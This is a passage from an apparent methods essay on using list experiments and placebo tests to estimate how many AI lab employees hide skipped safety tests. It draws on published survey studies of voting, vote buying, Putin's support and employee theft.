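The assumption is more plausible if people leave out the shortcut through carelessness. Someone who skims a list may miss an item whether or not they would admit to it, so r and q could be similar. How much a surveyor learns from a pass therefore depends on why they think people miscount. Suppose the surveyor initially gives even odds to two possibilities: all withholders count honestly, or half of them don't. If people hide the shortcut only out of fear, a pass is equally likely in both cases, and the odds stay even. If they miss it through carelessness,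 and admitters are as careless as withholders, a pass with 50 admitters raises the chance that all withholders count honestly from 50% to about 64%.

A failure is more useful because it shows that at least some of the answers are wrong. If people who openly admit to a shortcut leave it out of their counts, those who won't admit it are unlikely to include it more often. Suppose B is 0.7 and the surveyor can rule out false confessions, so r is 0.3. If withholders hide the shortcut at least as often, the item count captures at most 70% of them. Dividing their part of the combined estimate by 0.7 would then give a better lower bound, raising the estimate in the running example from 15.5% to 20%.

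The surveyor usually can't rule out false confessions. Hatz and Randahl point out that a failed test doesn't show which assumption is wrong. In their simulations of 2,000 respondents, the test consistently rejected the assumptions once about a quarter of the sample felt pressure to claim the trait falsely, even though everyone counted honestly. When that group instead had nothing to fear, the test rejected no more often than expected by chance. A lab with a mixture of frightened and relaxed teams would also pass if everyone counted honestly. Hatz and Randahl suggest running the test separately for groups that may feel different pressures, but 50 admitters are too few to divide.

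### How many admitters the test needs

Aronow and colleagues simulated surveys in which some of the people who answered yes to the direct question did so falsely. When 200 people answered yes and 20% of them did so falsely, the placebo test detected the problem about 30% of the time. With 800 people, it did so about 80% of the time. The 2014 version of the paper gives similar figures for people who admit the behavior when asked directly but leave it out of their count, and for people who change how they count the control items.

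Those simulations used control counts with a variance of 0.96. The running example's variance is 0.75, which gives the test slightly more power. The table below gives the approximate chance that the survey fails the test if nobody confesses falsely but some admitters leave the shortcut out of their counts.

| People who answer yes | 20% hide in the count | 50% hide | All hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7% | 18% | 61% |
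| 50 | 12% | 47% | 98% |
| 200 | 34% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 800 | 87% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

In a survey of 1,000 lab employees, about 50 would admit the shortcut when asked directly. About 73% of them would have to leave it out of their item counts for the survey to have an 80% chance of failing the placebo test. In a survey of 300, about 15 would admit it, and even if all 15 left it out of their counts, the survey would pass about 40% of the time.

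If a fifth of the people who admit to a shortcut when asked directly leave it out of their item count, the surveyor would need about 650 admitters to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If 5% of staff admit to a shortcut, that means surveying 13,000 people, more than twice Anthropic's workforce in September 2026. Aronow and colleagues acknowledge that the test is less useful for rare behaviours, and that sensitive behaviours are often rare. Fear makes the problem worse by reducing the number of people who answer yes. If 200 of 1,000 people surveyed had taken a shortcut and only one in ten of them admitted it, there would be 20 admitters. If nobody admitted it, the surveyor could not run the test.

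Control items that vary less would make the tests more powerful. With the pair of offsetting items described earlier, the variance of the control count drops to 0.50, and the share of the 50 admitters who would have to hide falls from about 73% to about 62%. According to Coppock, adjusting for background characteristics also increases the tests' power, although those details could help identify staff.

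Coppock's guide demonstrates the test on simulated data in which 500 people answer yes and 100 of them lower their count when they see the sensitive item. The survey correctly fails the test. But if the survey were repeated with those numbers, it would fail only about half the time, according to the formula used for the table. Few surveys of misconduct would get as many as 500 admissions.

### Failures on harmless topics

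Aronow and colleagues could run Placebo Test I twenty times in the Mechanical Turk studies, once for each combination of five topics, two question orders, and two studies (the original and a replication). The next table shows the measured differences, each of which should equal one except for chance variation.

| Topic | Yes answers per test | Original, direct question first | Original, lists first | Replication, direct question first | Replication, lists first |
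|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 299–328 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.74 (failed) |
| Public transport | 263–281 | 0.79 (failed) | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 (failed) |
| CNN | 206–255 | 0.70 (failed) | 0.85 | 0.71 (failed) | 0.76 |
| Muslim teachers | 42–55 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Spanish-speaking neighbours | 31–58 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.30 (failed) |

Luck alone would produce about one failure in twenty tests, but there were six. Five concerned nuclear power, public transport and CNN, topics on which people had little to hide. The tests on prejudice had little chance of detecting a problem because only 31 to 58 people said yes in each, so they don't show that people counted more honestly on that topic.

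Adding an item that people openly said applied to them should have raised their average count by 1. The increase averaged 0.83 across the twenty tests and was below 1 in sixteen of them. Fear of admitting an interest in public transport can't explain the shortfall.

Some of the failures could come from people falsely claiming to watch CNN or counting carelessly. Others could arise because people judge an item differently when it appears in a list. Someone asked only about public transport may call it important when choosing a neighbourhood, then consider it less important when it is listed beside good schools.

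In *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, Kuhn and Vivyan describe more evidence that people miscount on harmless subjects. A study by Kramon and Weghorst asked people to count items on a harmless list and also asked about each item directly. The counts disagreed with the direct answers in 60% of cases, and more often among people with weaker reading and number skills. Lab staff would probably do better, but an engineer answering in a hurry can still misread a list.

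Errors of this size would matter in a lab survey. If admitters and withholders each carelessly left the shortcut out of their counts 17% of the time, the combined estimate would be about 2.6 points too low, even if no one left it out because of fear. Placebo Test I detects such errors reasonably well when hundreds of people answer yes to the direct question.

A problem with the list can also produce an estimate that looks like evidence of fear. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues used item counts between late 2020 and mid-2022 to estimate support for the Russian president. Their estimates were 10 to 20 points lower than those in opinion polls, which would fit with frightened people overstating their support to pollsters. But further experiments suggested that the design of the lists was probably lowering the estimates.

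### Passing the test while missing the withholders

Kuhn and Vivyan ran item counts on voting after the 2017 general elections in New Zealand and London, and official records showed who had voted. The item on the list was having voted, although the embarrassing answer was not voting. People who admitted not voting should therefore have added nothing to their counts, so the correct difference in Placebo Test I was zero instead of one.

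In their supplement, Kuhn and Vivyan report a difference of 0.12 in New Zealand (p = 0.517) and 0.20 in London (p = 0.054). A p-value below 0.05 counts as a failure, so both surveys passed, though London passed only narrowly.

The official records gave a less favourable result. Kuhn and Vivyan estimated that the lists misclassified 39% of actual nonvoters as voters in New Zealand and 43% in London. The direct questions misclassified only 29% and 27%.

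These figures allow a rough estimate of how the withholders counted. In New Zealand, 71 of every 100 nonvoters admitted it when asked directly. The difference of 0.12 suggests that about 88% of them, or 62 to 63 people, counted honestly. The item count found about 61 nonvoters in total, which suggests that it revealed none of the 29 who hid it when asked directly. The same calculation for London also suggests that the list revealed none of the withholders.

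This estimate is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the share of nonvoters that the list missed runs from 6% to 73% in New Zealand and from 20% to 65% in London. The calculation also assumes that everyone who admitted not voting was telling the truth. The two surveys show that an item count can pass the test even when its estimates suggest that withholders are hiding, but they can't establish that withholders always hide in the count.

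### Placebo Test II

Placebo Test II checks treatment independence. The surveyor subtracts the share who answer yes in the four-item half from the share in the five-item half. The result should be zero apart from luck, and the test statistic is the difference divided by its standard error:

z = (p₅ − p₄) ÷ √(p₅(1 − p₅) ÷ N₅ + p₄(1 − p₄) ÷ N₄)

Here p₅ and p₄ are the shares who answer yes in the two halves, and N₅ and N₄ are the total numbers of respondents in each. This test uses every respondent's answer, whether yes or no, so it needs fewer admissions than Placebo Test I.

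When the lists came first in the original Mechanical Turk study, two topics failed Placebo Test II. People who had seen nuclear power on their list were 8.6 percentage points less likely to support it when asked directly, and those who had seen CNN on theirs were 13.2 points more likely to say they watched it. In the replication, the nuclear power effect shrank to 0.3 points, but the CNN effect was still 9.2 points. Aronow and colleagues concluded that the CNN effect was real. The two questions on prejudice passed both times.

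Seeing CNN on a list may have reminded people that they sometimes watched it. A list could similarly remind a lab employee of a test skipped ten months ago and make an honest yes more likely. It could also frighten another employee into answering no. If the two effects were equally large, the survey would pass Placebo Test II even though the list had changed many answers.

If half of the admitters in the five-item group became too frightened to answer yes, 2.5% of that group would admit to a shortcut, compared with 5% of the other group. A survey of 1,000 people would have about a 55% chance of failing the test, and a survey of 300 about a 21% chance. Failure would be useful evidence that simply reading the sensitive item makes staff more guarded, but it would not show whether the frightened staff had counted honestly. Their changed answers would also raise the combined estimate by only about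 one percentage point.

### Which question to ask first

Asking the direct question first guarantees treatment independence but reveals the topic before respondents see the list. If the direct question comes last, the list can affect the answer to it. The published tests don't show which order is better. In the original Mechanical Turk study, two topics failed Placebo Test I when the direct question came first, and none failed when the lists came first. In the replication, one topic failed with the direct question first and three failed with the lists first.

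Randomising the order lets the surveyor run Placebo Test II on the people who saw the list first and compare the results between orders. With 1,000 lab employees, however, each order would have only about 25 admitters. Placebo Test I would have an 80% chance of detecting that admitters hid the shortcut only if nearly all of them did.

Comparing the combined estimates from the two orders would not help much either. Suppose every withholder counts honestly when the list comes first but hides the shortcut when the direct question comes first. The two estimates would then average 20% and 5%, respectively, but a survey of 1,000 people would have only about a 27% chance of detecting the difference.

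Putting the two questions far apart, as Eady advises, is easier in a longer survey. Kuhn and Vivyan's New Zealand survey put at least 41 questions between the list and the direct question. In London, the polling company YouGov had asked the same people directly in the days after the election, about two weeks before the survey began. A lab could also ask the two questions on different days, but the surveyor would then need a code to link each employee's answers. Staff who doubt the survey's anonymity would have good reason to object to such a code.

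### The record that a direct answer creates

A yes to the direct question is a written admission, whereas a count helps hide which items apply to the respondent. The running example would produce 50 such admissions.

Combining each person's count with their direct answer exposes a few more people. Of the roughly 75 withholders in the five-item half, three or four would have an honest count of five. If they reported that count and then answered no to the direct question, their records would show that they had taken a shortcut and denied it.

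Aronow and colleagues' warning about endangered respondents applies less strongly to staff who risk only their jobs, but the benefit of asking them directly would still have to justify that risk. The gain in precision is too small to do so. In a survey of 1,000, Placebo Test I would usually miss the problem if a fifth of admitters left the shortcut out of their counts. It also can't check whether withholders count honestly, which is the main uncertainty. These benefits seem too small to justify asking everyone in a frightened workforce to admit to misconduct or deny it.

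Collecting the answers anonymously reduces the risk that an admission will harm the person who made it, but frightened staff doubt the promise of anonymity. If they fully believed it, they could answer the direct question honestly, and the surveyor would hardly need an item count. If the promise failed, a leaked yes to the direct question would do them far more damage than a leaked count of three.

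An outside host offers better protection. For the London survey, YouGov gave Kuhn and Vivyan the names and addresses they needed to check voting records, then removed personal details from the survey answers before sending them. The researchers could not connect an answer to a person, although YouGov could. A lab survey doesn't need to match answers to official records, so its host would not have to keep names. The host could also delete the individual answers after calculating the results, because Placebo Test I needs only the number of people who answered yes in each half and the average and variance of their counts. This would limit what a later leak could reveal, but staff would still have to trust the host when they answered.

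London voters also risked less by answering than lab staff would. The register showing who voted was open to the public for a year, so a leaked survey answer would have revealed little that people couldn't already look up. A leaked answer from a lab engineer could reveal a skipped safety test that no public register records.

The surveyor could also put the direct question to fewer people. In Kuhn and Vivyan's London survey, only people who had received the shorter list were asked it. At a lab, this would spare half the staff the question, and nobody would be asked it after seeing the sensitive item on a list. But neither placebo test would be possible, because both compare direct answers from the two halves. Neither is possible when a separate group answers the direct question, as in the survey of AI use by Sehgal and colleagues.

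To keep the tests, the surveyor could put the direct question to only a random fifth of each half. In a survey of 1,000, this would reduce the expected number of admissions from 50 to 10 and false denials from 150 to 30. Placebo Test I would then fail less than half the time if every admitter left the shortcut out of their count. Asking for volunteers would be worse, because the people most willing to answer would probably be the least frightened.

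Placebo Test I is best at finding careless counting, which a surveyor can check for without asking about misconduct. In a pilot, the surveyor could replace the shortcut, both on the list and in the direct question, with something common and harmless, such as drinking coffee on most working days. If 800 of 1,000 people said yes and a fifth of them left the item out of their counts, the pilot would fail the test about 87% of the time. The surveyor could then correct the list or its instructions before asking anyone about shortcuts. A pass would suggest that most staff count carefully when they have nothing to hide.

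## How item counts have performed against known truth and under threat

A pilot about coffee can't show how people answer item-count questions when they have something to hide. The ideal study would survey people who feared punishment and whose true answers researchers could look up, but no such survey appears to exist. Researchers have checked item counts against official records mainly for voting, where an honest answer is embarrassing at worst. When people fear a government or an employer, there are usually no records to check.

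### Surveys checked against official records

In the turnout surveys by Kuhn and Vivyan, both lists passed Placebo Test I but missed about two fifths of the people who had not voted. Kuhn and Vivyan used the electoral register to divide respondents into voters and nonvoters, then calculated the difference in means within each group. They could not check each person's count against the register because a count doesn't show whether that person claimed to have voted.

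Among people who had voted, adding the statement about voting should have raised the average count by one. Any shortfall was the share of voters wrongly counted as nonvoters. Among people who had not voted, the statement should have added nothing, so any increase was the share of nonvoters wrongly counted as voters. The last row of the table combines the two error rates, weighted by group size.

| | New Zealand, direct question | New Zealand, item count | London, direct question | London, item count |
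|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters counted as nonvoters | 0.2% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| Nonvoters counted as voters | 29% | 39% | 27% | 43% |
| All respondents counted wrongly | 1.9% | 9.2% | 4.8% | 12.5% |

Almost nobody who has voted denies it when asked, so most of the direct question's errors came from nonvoters, who made up only 5.5% of the New Zealand sample and 13% of the London sample. The item count did no better among nonvoters, and it also produced errors among voters. Because there were so many voters, a small error rate among them had a large effect. In New Zealand, the item count was wrong for about 240 voters and 73 nonvoters.

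The 95% intervals for the errors among voters are wide, at 2% to 13% in New Zealand and 0% to 16% in London. The direct question still did better overall, by about 7 points in New Zealand and 8 in London, which is more than chance would easily explain.

An item count can still give an accurate total if its errors cancel out. In London, the item count wrongly included about as many voters as the nonvoters it missed, so it put nonvoting at about 14% when the true figure in the sample was 13%. In New Zealand, the errors did not cancel, and the item count gave about 10% when the true figure was 5.5%. Researchers needed the register to tell which estimate was accurate.

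Simpler checks would have favoured the item count in both places. Compared with nonvoting in the whole electorate, the direct question was about 16 points too low in each survey, and the item count was only 10 or 11 points too low. Most researchers lack even that benchmark and assume that a higher estimate of bad behaviour is more accurate. Item counts gave significantly higher estimates than direct questions in 63% of 48 comparisons that Kuhn and Vivyan cite. But in their own surveys, the higher estimates came from voters miscounted as nonvoters, and there was little sign that the lists had made nonvoters more honest.

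These error rates don't transfer directly to a lab, because the item on the turnout lists was voting, the respectable behaviour. A voter who overlooked it looked like a nonvoter, which raised the estimate of nonvoting. On a lab survey the item would be taking a shortcut, so an employee who had taken one but overlooked the item would look like someone who hadn't, which would lower the estimate of shortcuts.

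Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) studied a more divisive subject, a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure in Mississippi. They asked people how they had voted, both directly and by three indirect methods, and compared the answers with the official result. The direct question understated the vote against the measure. The item count, one of the three indirect methods, came closer, though the other two had less bias. This is encouraging, but Kuhn and Vivyan point out that a comparison with an overall result can't show whether an estimate improved because people were more honest or because careless errors happened to move it toward the true figure.

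### What careless answers do to the estimate

Suppose a share g of respondents pick a number at random. With four items they choose between 0 and 4, which averages 2. With five items they choose between 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. The difference in means among these guessers is 0.5 whatever they have done, so if everybody else counts honestly, the survey's estimate averages:

(1 − g)π + 0.5g

Kuhn and Vivyan estimate that at least 7% of their respondents answered carelessly, or 14% if careless answers were as likely to be right as wrong. Earlier simulation studies had assumed 3%.

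If 14% of lab staff guessed, a true prevalence of 20% would produce an average estimate of 24%. At a lab where only 2% had taken an unreported shortcut, the estimate would average almost 9%, more than four times the true rate. Ahlquist (2018) explains in *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators* that as a behaviour becomes rarer, errors make up more of the measured difference. Careless respondents would therefore inflate the estimate most at labs where shortcuts are rare.

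A random guess averages half the highest available number, so one extra item adds half a point however long the list is. Longer lists therefore don't remove this bias, contrary to what Ahlquist suggests.

Careless respondents who always choose 2 add nothing to the difference in means, so if 14% of staff did so, the estimate would fall from 20% to about 17%. Among those who always choose the highest number, the difference is one full item. Ahlquist treats this habit as a worst case and has no evidence that it is common, but if 3% of staff had it, a true prevalence of 2% would appear as 5%.

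To find careless respondents in London, Kuhn and Vivyan asked people, two questions after the list, to recall its first and last items. About 39% could recall neither. The researchers classified 12% of the sample as probably careless because these people failed the memory test and were among the fastest quarter to answer. For this group, the item count was much less accurate than the direct question. For everybody else the two methods were about equally accurate, so removing careless respondents would not have made the item count better than the direct question.

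An item count can improve more on a direct question when the behaviour is more common or people hide it more often. People who had not voted and denied it were only 1.6% of the sample in New Zealand and 3.5% in London. In the running example, withholders are 15% of respondents, and the direct question gets all of them wrong. If 14% of staff guess, the item count gets half of the guessers wrong, or 7% of respondents. It makes fewer errors than the direct question if the withholders who don't guess count honestly, but loses that advantage once about 62% of them also leave the shortcut out of their counts.

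### Vote buying and support for authoritarian governments

Vote buying resembles a safety shortcut because the respondent may have broken a rule and somebody powerful may want it kept quiet. Blair and colleagues found that direct questions about vote buying gave estimates 8.4 percentage points lower than item counts on average, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 13.3 points. In 21 studies where they expected people to exaggerate their support for an authoritarian regime, direct questions gave estimates 14.2 points higher than item counts on average. Both figures include the corrections in *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*.

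Both gaps are in the direction we would expect if respondents were afraid. The 15-point bias in the running example is about as large as the average for authoritarian regimes, but much larger than the 3.5 points Blair and colleagues found across all topics they expected people to underreport.

The gap between direct answers and item counts varies widely across studies. *Using List Experiments to Study Vote Buying* (Kao and Lust, 2022) cites a survey in Nicaragua in which 2% of voters admitted being offered gifts or services for their votes, while the item count suggested nearly one in four. In Turkey, the figures were 16% and 35%. The Nigerian survey described earlier found a large gap in the opposite direction. Based on the spread of past results, Blair and colleagues predict that a new study of vote buying could plausibly find a direct estimate anywhere from 25 points below the item count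 to 8 points above it.

Each gap is the difference between two sets of answers, neither of which is known to be true. If frightened people also hide the behaviour in their counts, the gap understates the bias. Careless answers can also create a gap when nobody is hiding anything. For example, if 5% of people had sold their votes and all of them admitted it, but 14% of respondents guessed on the list, the item-count estimate would average 11%. A researcher would see a gap of about 6 points, not far from the average for vote buying, and might conclude that more than half of the vote-sellers had lied.

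### Russian estimates of support for Putin

Surveys of Russian support for Vladimir Putin show how hard it is to interpret a gap between item-count estimates and direct answers. In early 2015, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used item counts to estimate his support at about 80%, within 10 points of the direct answers. In one survey, respondents given a list of three other politicians supported an average of 1.11 of them, while those whose list also included Putin supported 1.92. The difference implies 81% support for Putin, compared with 86% when respondents were asked directly. The researchers concluded that his popularity was largely genuine.

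The gaps were much larger in the later surveys by Gehlbach and colleagues, each of about 1,600 people. They also ran several lists about people Russians had little reason to lie about, such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. The table gives some of the results, with a range where they used more than one list or survey.

| Person | When | Support, direct question | Support, item count |
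|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Pavel Grudinin, a Communist presidential candidate | June 2021 | 30% | 18% |
| Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader | February and March 2021 | 20–22% | 15–23% |
| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 23–40% |

In 2021, the item count put support for Castro and for Brezhnev 22 points below the direct answers, about the same gap as for Putin. Russians were probably not as afraid to criticise Castro as their own president. Gehlbach and colleagues think people tend to leave out more items as a list gets longer, which they call artificial deflation. They can't rule out some false support for Putin, but they think it more plausible that he was about as popular as the polls suggested.

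This casts doubt on some of the evidence from other authoritarian countries. The average gap of 14.2 points is smaller than the one undercounting seems to have produced for Castro in 2021, so some of the 14.2 points may come from the lists themselves.

Navalny is the closest comparison for lab staff, because people had reason to deny supporting him. His item-count estimates were close to the direct answers, but that doesn't rule out hidden support, because the lists may have undercounted. If the direct answers about Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin were honest, the 2021 lists missed between 36% and 40% of their supporters. If the lists also missed 40% of Navalny's supporters, his true support was between 25% and 38%, and many of those supporters denied it when asked directly. This correction is speculative, because the undercount varied from list to list. Still, undercounting could conceal fear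 at a lab in the same way. If a list missed 40% of shortcut-takers in the running example, the estimate would fall from 20% to 12%, and the gap between it and the direct answers, which indicates withholding, would shrink from 15 points to 7.

The kind of control item may also matter. In June 2022, some lists used statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level" instead of politicians. The item count fell short of the direct answers by 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro on the lists of statements, and by 21 and 14 points on the lists of politicians. A lab survey would have to use statements too.

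### Lowering the count to keep a distance

People who have done nothing wrong may also want to make that completely clear. In *A Scent of Strategy*, Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024) asked 1,965 Spaniards online how many groups on a list they felt antipathy towards. The sensitive item was immigrants, and the control items included drug dealers and multi-millionaires. Overall, the item count estimated that 12.4% felt antipathy towards immigrants, slightly below the 15.9% who admitted it when asked directly.

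Among left-wing respondents, however, the item count gave an impossible estimate of −11%, because those who saw immigrants on their list reported fewer groups than those who did not. When asked directly, 5% of left-wing respondents admitted the antipathy. Rinken and colleagues suspect that some of them lowered their totals so that nobody could think they disliked immigrants. A respondent who disliked three of the other groups might have reported two, or even one.

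The negative result is significant only at the 90% level, so it may be partly due to chance. But the researchers argue that ordinary confusion would not explain why it appeared only among respondents on the left, when everyone saw the same lists. They also cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Ehler and colleagues, in which item counts performed disappointingly on highly sensitive subjects.

If the true figure for left-wing respondents was 5%, the longer list lowered their average count by 0.16, as if about one in six had left out a control item. The same reaction across a lab would reduce the estimate in the running example from 20% to 4%, below the share who admit a shortcut directly.

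### Theft by employees

Employee theft is closer to the lab case, because the employer could fire the respondent. Wimbush and Dalton (1997), in *Base-Rate for Employee Theft*, studied staff with access to cash, supplies or goods that they could easily sell. They used an item count and also randomised response, in which a chance device such as a coin toss helps disguise each person's answer. Both methods estimated that over 50% had stolen, depending on how much stealing counts as more than trivial.

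*Base Rates of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Atamanik-Dunphy, 2009) reports figures of 59.2% from randomised response and 28.2% from a conventional survey in the same research. Random guessing could not have produced a gap this large, because it only pulls an estimate towards 50%. If the true figure had been 28.2%, about 30% of respondents would have had to choose the highest number on the list to push the item-count estimate to 50%. More likely, many thieves who would not confess on an ordinary questionnaire included the theft in their counts.

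This is the most encouraging result for a survey of lab staff, though nobody knew who had stolen. Two indirect methods can also agree because they share an error, for instance if both confuse respondents.

The definition of theft can affect how many workers admit to it as much as the survey method does. Atamanik-Dunphy describes an anonymous survey of 872 fast-food workers in which 62% directly admitted taking cash or property, a category that included eating the employer's food. In larger anonymous surveys, 28% of manufacturing workers, 33% of hospital workers and 35% of retail workers admitted theft, while between 65% and 82% admitted a broader group of lapses that included lateness, absence, and deliberately slow or sloppy work.

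Deliberately sloppy work is similar to skimming a code review. If lab staff were as frank as these workers, far more than 5% might admit a shortcut when asked directly. But skipping a safety test at a company under public scrutiny is probably harder to admit than arriving late for work at a hospital, so we can't tell from the older surveys how frank lab staff would be.

Item-count estimates of how many professionals break safety rules are hard to find. The Prolific survey about AI use also concerned a lapse in people's paid work and found a gap of only about 3 points, but those workers were not risking their careers.

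### Which problems would affect lab staff

An item count does not protect respondents who reveal which items apply to them. Kao and Lust surveyed more than 3,400 people face to face in Kenya, Malawi and Zambia. The sensitive item was becoming more likely to vote for a candidate because of gifts, money or favours. Interviewers turned away while respondents counted, and respondents entered the number on a tablet themselves. Even so, interviewers reported that 55% of respondents revealed which items they had done. About 22% of respondents called the question too complicated to answer properly. Both problems were more common among people with no more than primary schooling.

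An online survey of lab staff should avoid most of this, because respondents would have no interviewer to talk to and the web page would accept only a number. Confusion should also be rare, since engineers would only need to count to five.

Haste is less likely to go away. The London survey was online and its respondents were relatively well educated, yet about one in eight seemed to rush through the list. Kuhn and Vivyan expect more carelessness among people with less schooling, so their 7% to 14% is a reasonable starting guess for a lab. Staff who sought out the survey might take more care than a paid panel, but staff whose company sent it to everyone might rush through it between meetings.

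Education also offers no obvious protection against artificial deflation, since nobody has established why it happens. In Spain, left-wing respondents at every level of education gave lower counts when immigrants were on the list, although the education groups were too small for firm conclusions. These respondents seem to have understood the question well enough to worry about how a high count would look. Lab staff who pride themselves on following safety rules might lower their counts for the same reason.

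## Checks and bounds that do not need direct admissions

A surveyor who does not ask lab staff the direct question cannot run either placebo test, but can still check the counts for patterns that honest counting could not produce. The surveyor can also allow for some staff hiding shortcuts and calculate how much the estimate could be missing, or change the question so that staff have less reason to hide them.

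### Impossible shares

Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, propose a test that uses the whole distribution of counts instead of only the averages. In the running example, 68.0% of the four-item half report a count of two or fewer, compared with 59.3% of the five-item half. Only one kind of person would report two or fewer on the short list and more than two on the long one: someone with exactly two control items who has also taken a shortcut. These people therefore make up 8.7% of staff. The same subtraction works for every other type of respondent:

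- share with y control items and a shortcut: F₄(y) − F₅(y)
- share with y control items and no shortcut: F₅(y) − F₄(y − 1)

F₄(y) and F₅(y) are the shares of the four-item and five-item halves who report y or fewer items. No group can make up less than 0% of staff, so if a calculated share is further below zero than chance would explain, the surveyor rejects the assumption of no design effects.

The test can't detect employees who leave the shortcut out of their count because they are afraid. Their answers look exactly like those of colleagues with the same control items who never took a shortcut. If all 200 shortcut-takers did this, the two halves would have the same distribution of counts, every estimated share of shortcut-takers would be zero, and the survey would pass. As Blair and Imai note, lying about the sensitive item cannot by itself produce a negative share.

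The test can detect people lowering their totals because the list alarms them. Suppose one in ten of those who see the longer list report one item fewer than they should. The estimate then falls from 20% to about 10%, and the estimated share of staff with a shortcut and no control items is −1.4%. With 1,000 respondents, that share has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the survey would usually pass the test anyway. A stronger reaction is easier to detect. The estimated shares of shortcut-takers add up to the difference in means, so if the overall estimate is negative, as it was for left-wing Spaniards asked about immigrants, at least one of the shares must be negative too.

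According to Blair and Imai, the test has more power when few people have the sensitive trait and the sensitive item makes people lower their counts, which is probably the situation at a lab. But it can miss a design effect if some people raise their counts while others lower them.

*Three Essays on Survey Methods and Their Applications to Measuring Political Behavior* (Li 2022) reports that two well-known lists fail the test. One, which Kuklinski and colleagues analysed, is about a black family moving in next door. The other is about the Mississippi abortion referendum. It came closer to the official result than the direct question did, so a list can evidently break an assumption and still improve on asking directly.

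Blair and Imai also offer a model that estimates how many people hide the sensitive item because an honest count would be the maximum, or because it would be the only item they counted. The model assumes that the sensitive item is unrelated to the control items after adjusting for respondents' background. In the running example, it would cover the four or five shortcut-takers whose honest count is five, but not the far larger number whose honest count is two or three and who leave the shortcut out because they distrust the survey.

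### Placebo statements

A longer list may change people's counts even if the extra item is harmless. To measure this, a surveyor can give a separate group the control items plus a placebo statement, which is false for everyone. If list length has no effect, this group's average count should match that of the group given only the control items.

Ostwald and Riambau (2019), in *Placebo Statements in List Experiments*, tried this with 1,249 people in Singapore, whom student interviewers surveyed face to face in 2016 and 2017. The placebo statement was that the respondent had an invitation to dine with the prime minister at his official residence the following week. It raised the average count from 1.72 to 1.85, as if 13% of respondents had been invited. The effect depended heavily on education:

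| Schooling | Average count, four items | Average count with placebo statement | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary or none | 1.49 | 2.08 | 146 |
| Secondary | 1.70 | 1.83 | 374 |
| College or above | 1.74 | 1.74 | 400 |

Ostwald and Riambau suspect that some people choose a number near the middle of the scale instead of counting, and the middle rises as the list gets longer. They found a similar pattern in an online American survey of 3,000 people, where adding a false statement to the list raised the average count by 0.07. Their meta-analysis of results from three earlier studies put the inflation at about 0.08.

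The result for college graduates is reassuring but not conclusive for a survey of engineers. If their counts varied as much as those in the running example, the 95% interval around the zero difference would extend about 17 points either way. Educated people can still rush through a survey, as many of the London respondents did.

Ostwald and Riambau recommend adding a placebo statement to the control list so that both lists have the same length. At a lab, staff given the four-item control list might also see "I spent New Year's Eve at a research station in Antarctica". The statement should be obviously false but not so absurd that people stop taking the survey seriously. If everyone recognises it as false, it adds no noise.

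When the lists are of equal length, random guessers average 2.5 in both halves of the sample, so they add nothing to the difference in means. Guessing still biases the estimate, but always downwards. If 14% of staff guess, a true prevalence of 20% produces an average estimate of 17%, instead of 24% with unequal lists, and a true prevalence of 2% produces 1.7% instead of almost 9%.

A placebo statement, such as one about a dinner invitation nobody received, can't show whether people withhold true answers, because they have nothing to hide. It tests only whether the extra line changes how people count the other items. A surveyor could test whether alarm lowers the counts by using a frightening false statement, such as "I sold confidential model files to a competitor". If the average count fell, people who had done nothing wrong would be lowering their totals. With 500 people in each group,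 however, the survey would have only about a 45% chance of detecting the effect if one in ten people did this. Even a clear result would not show how people respond when they have something to hide.

### Agreement between two lists

A double list gives two estimates of the same prevalence, one from each list. If they differ by more than chance would explain, at least one list is faulty. Perhaps too many people reach the maximum on list A, or an item on list B looks different beside a safety shortcut. This is worth checking because the undercount varied from list to list in the Russian surveys about Putin and Castro.

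If each list has four control items, every respondent sees the same nine statements, and only the list containing the shortcut differs. The difference between the two lists' estimates equals the difference between the two halves' average totals across both lists. An employee who omits the shortcut from their count on whichever list it appears has the same total in either half. If half of the withholders did this, both lists would give the same estimate, about 12.5%.

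Comparing the two estimates therefore tests whether people treat the two lists alike. It could detect withholding by people who trusted the first list and became suspicious by the second, but not by people who distrusted both. Even the first kind would be hard to detect with 1,000 respondents. If the control counts are unrelated, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 8 points, so it would have to reach 16 points to be statistically significant. Matching the control items across the lists makes the prevalence estimate more precise but weakens this check. With a correlation of 0.5 between the control counts, the difference would have to reach 19 points.

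### Bounds under a weaker assumption

None of these checks can establish that everybody counts honestly, so Li works out what can be inferred from the counts if some people don't. The method, first published in *Relaxing the No Liars Assumption in List Experiment Analyses* (2019), replaces the no-liars assumption with the weaker assumption that, among people who have taken a shortcut, those for whom every control item is also true are at least as likely to hide it as the others. This is plausible because an honest count would reveal that they had taken one. The method still assumes that there are no design effects and that nobody counts a shortcut they never took.

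The lower bound is the ordinary difference in means. To see where the upper bound comes from, suppose the control items were mostly small workplace lapses, so that people with high control counts were also more likely to have taken a shortcut. The two halves might then report these counts:

| Number of items | Four-item half | Five-item half | This many control items, counted the shortcut | This many control items, did not count a shortcut | Most who could be hiding one |
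|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 22.5% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 21.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 43.5% | 38.5% | 6.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 27.5% | 23.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
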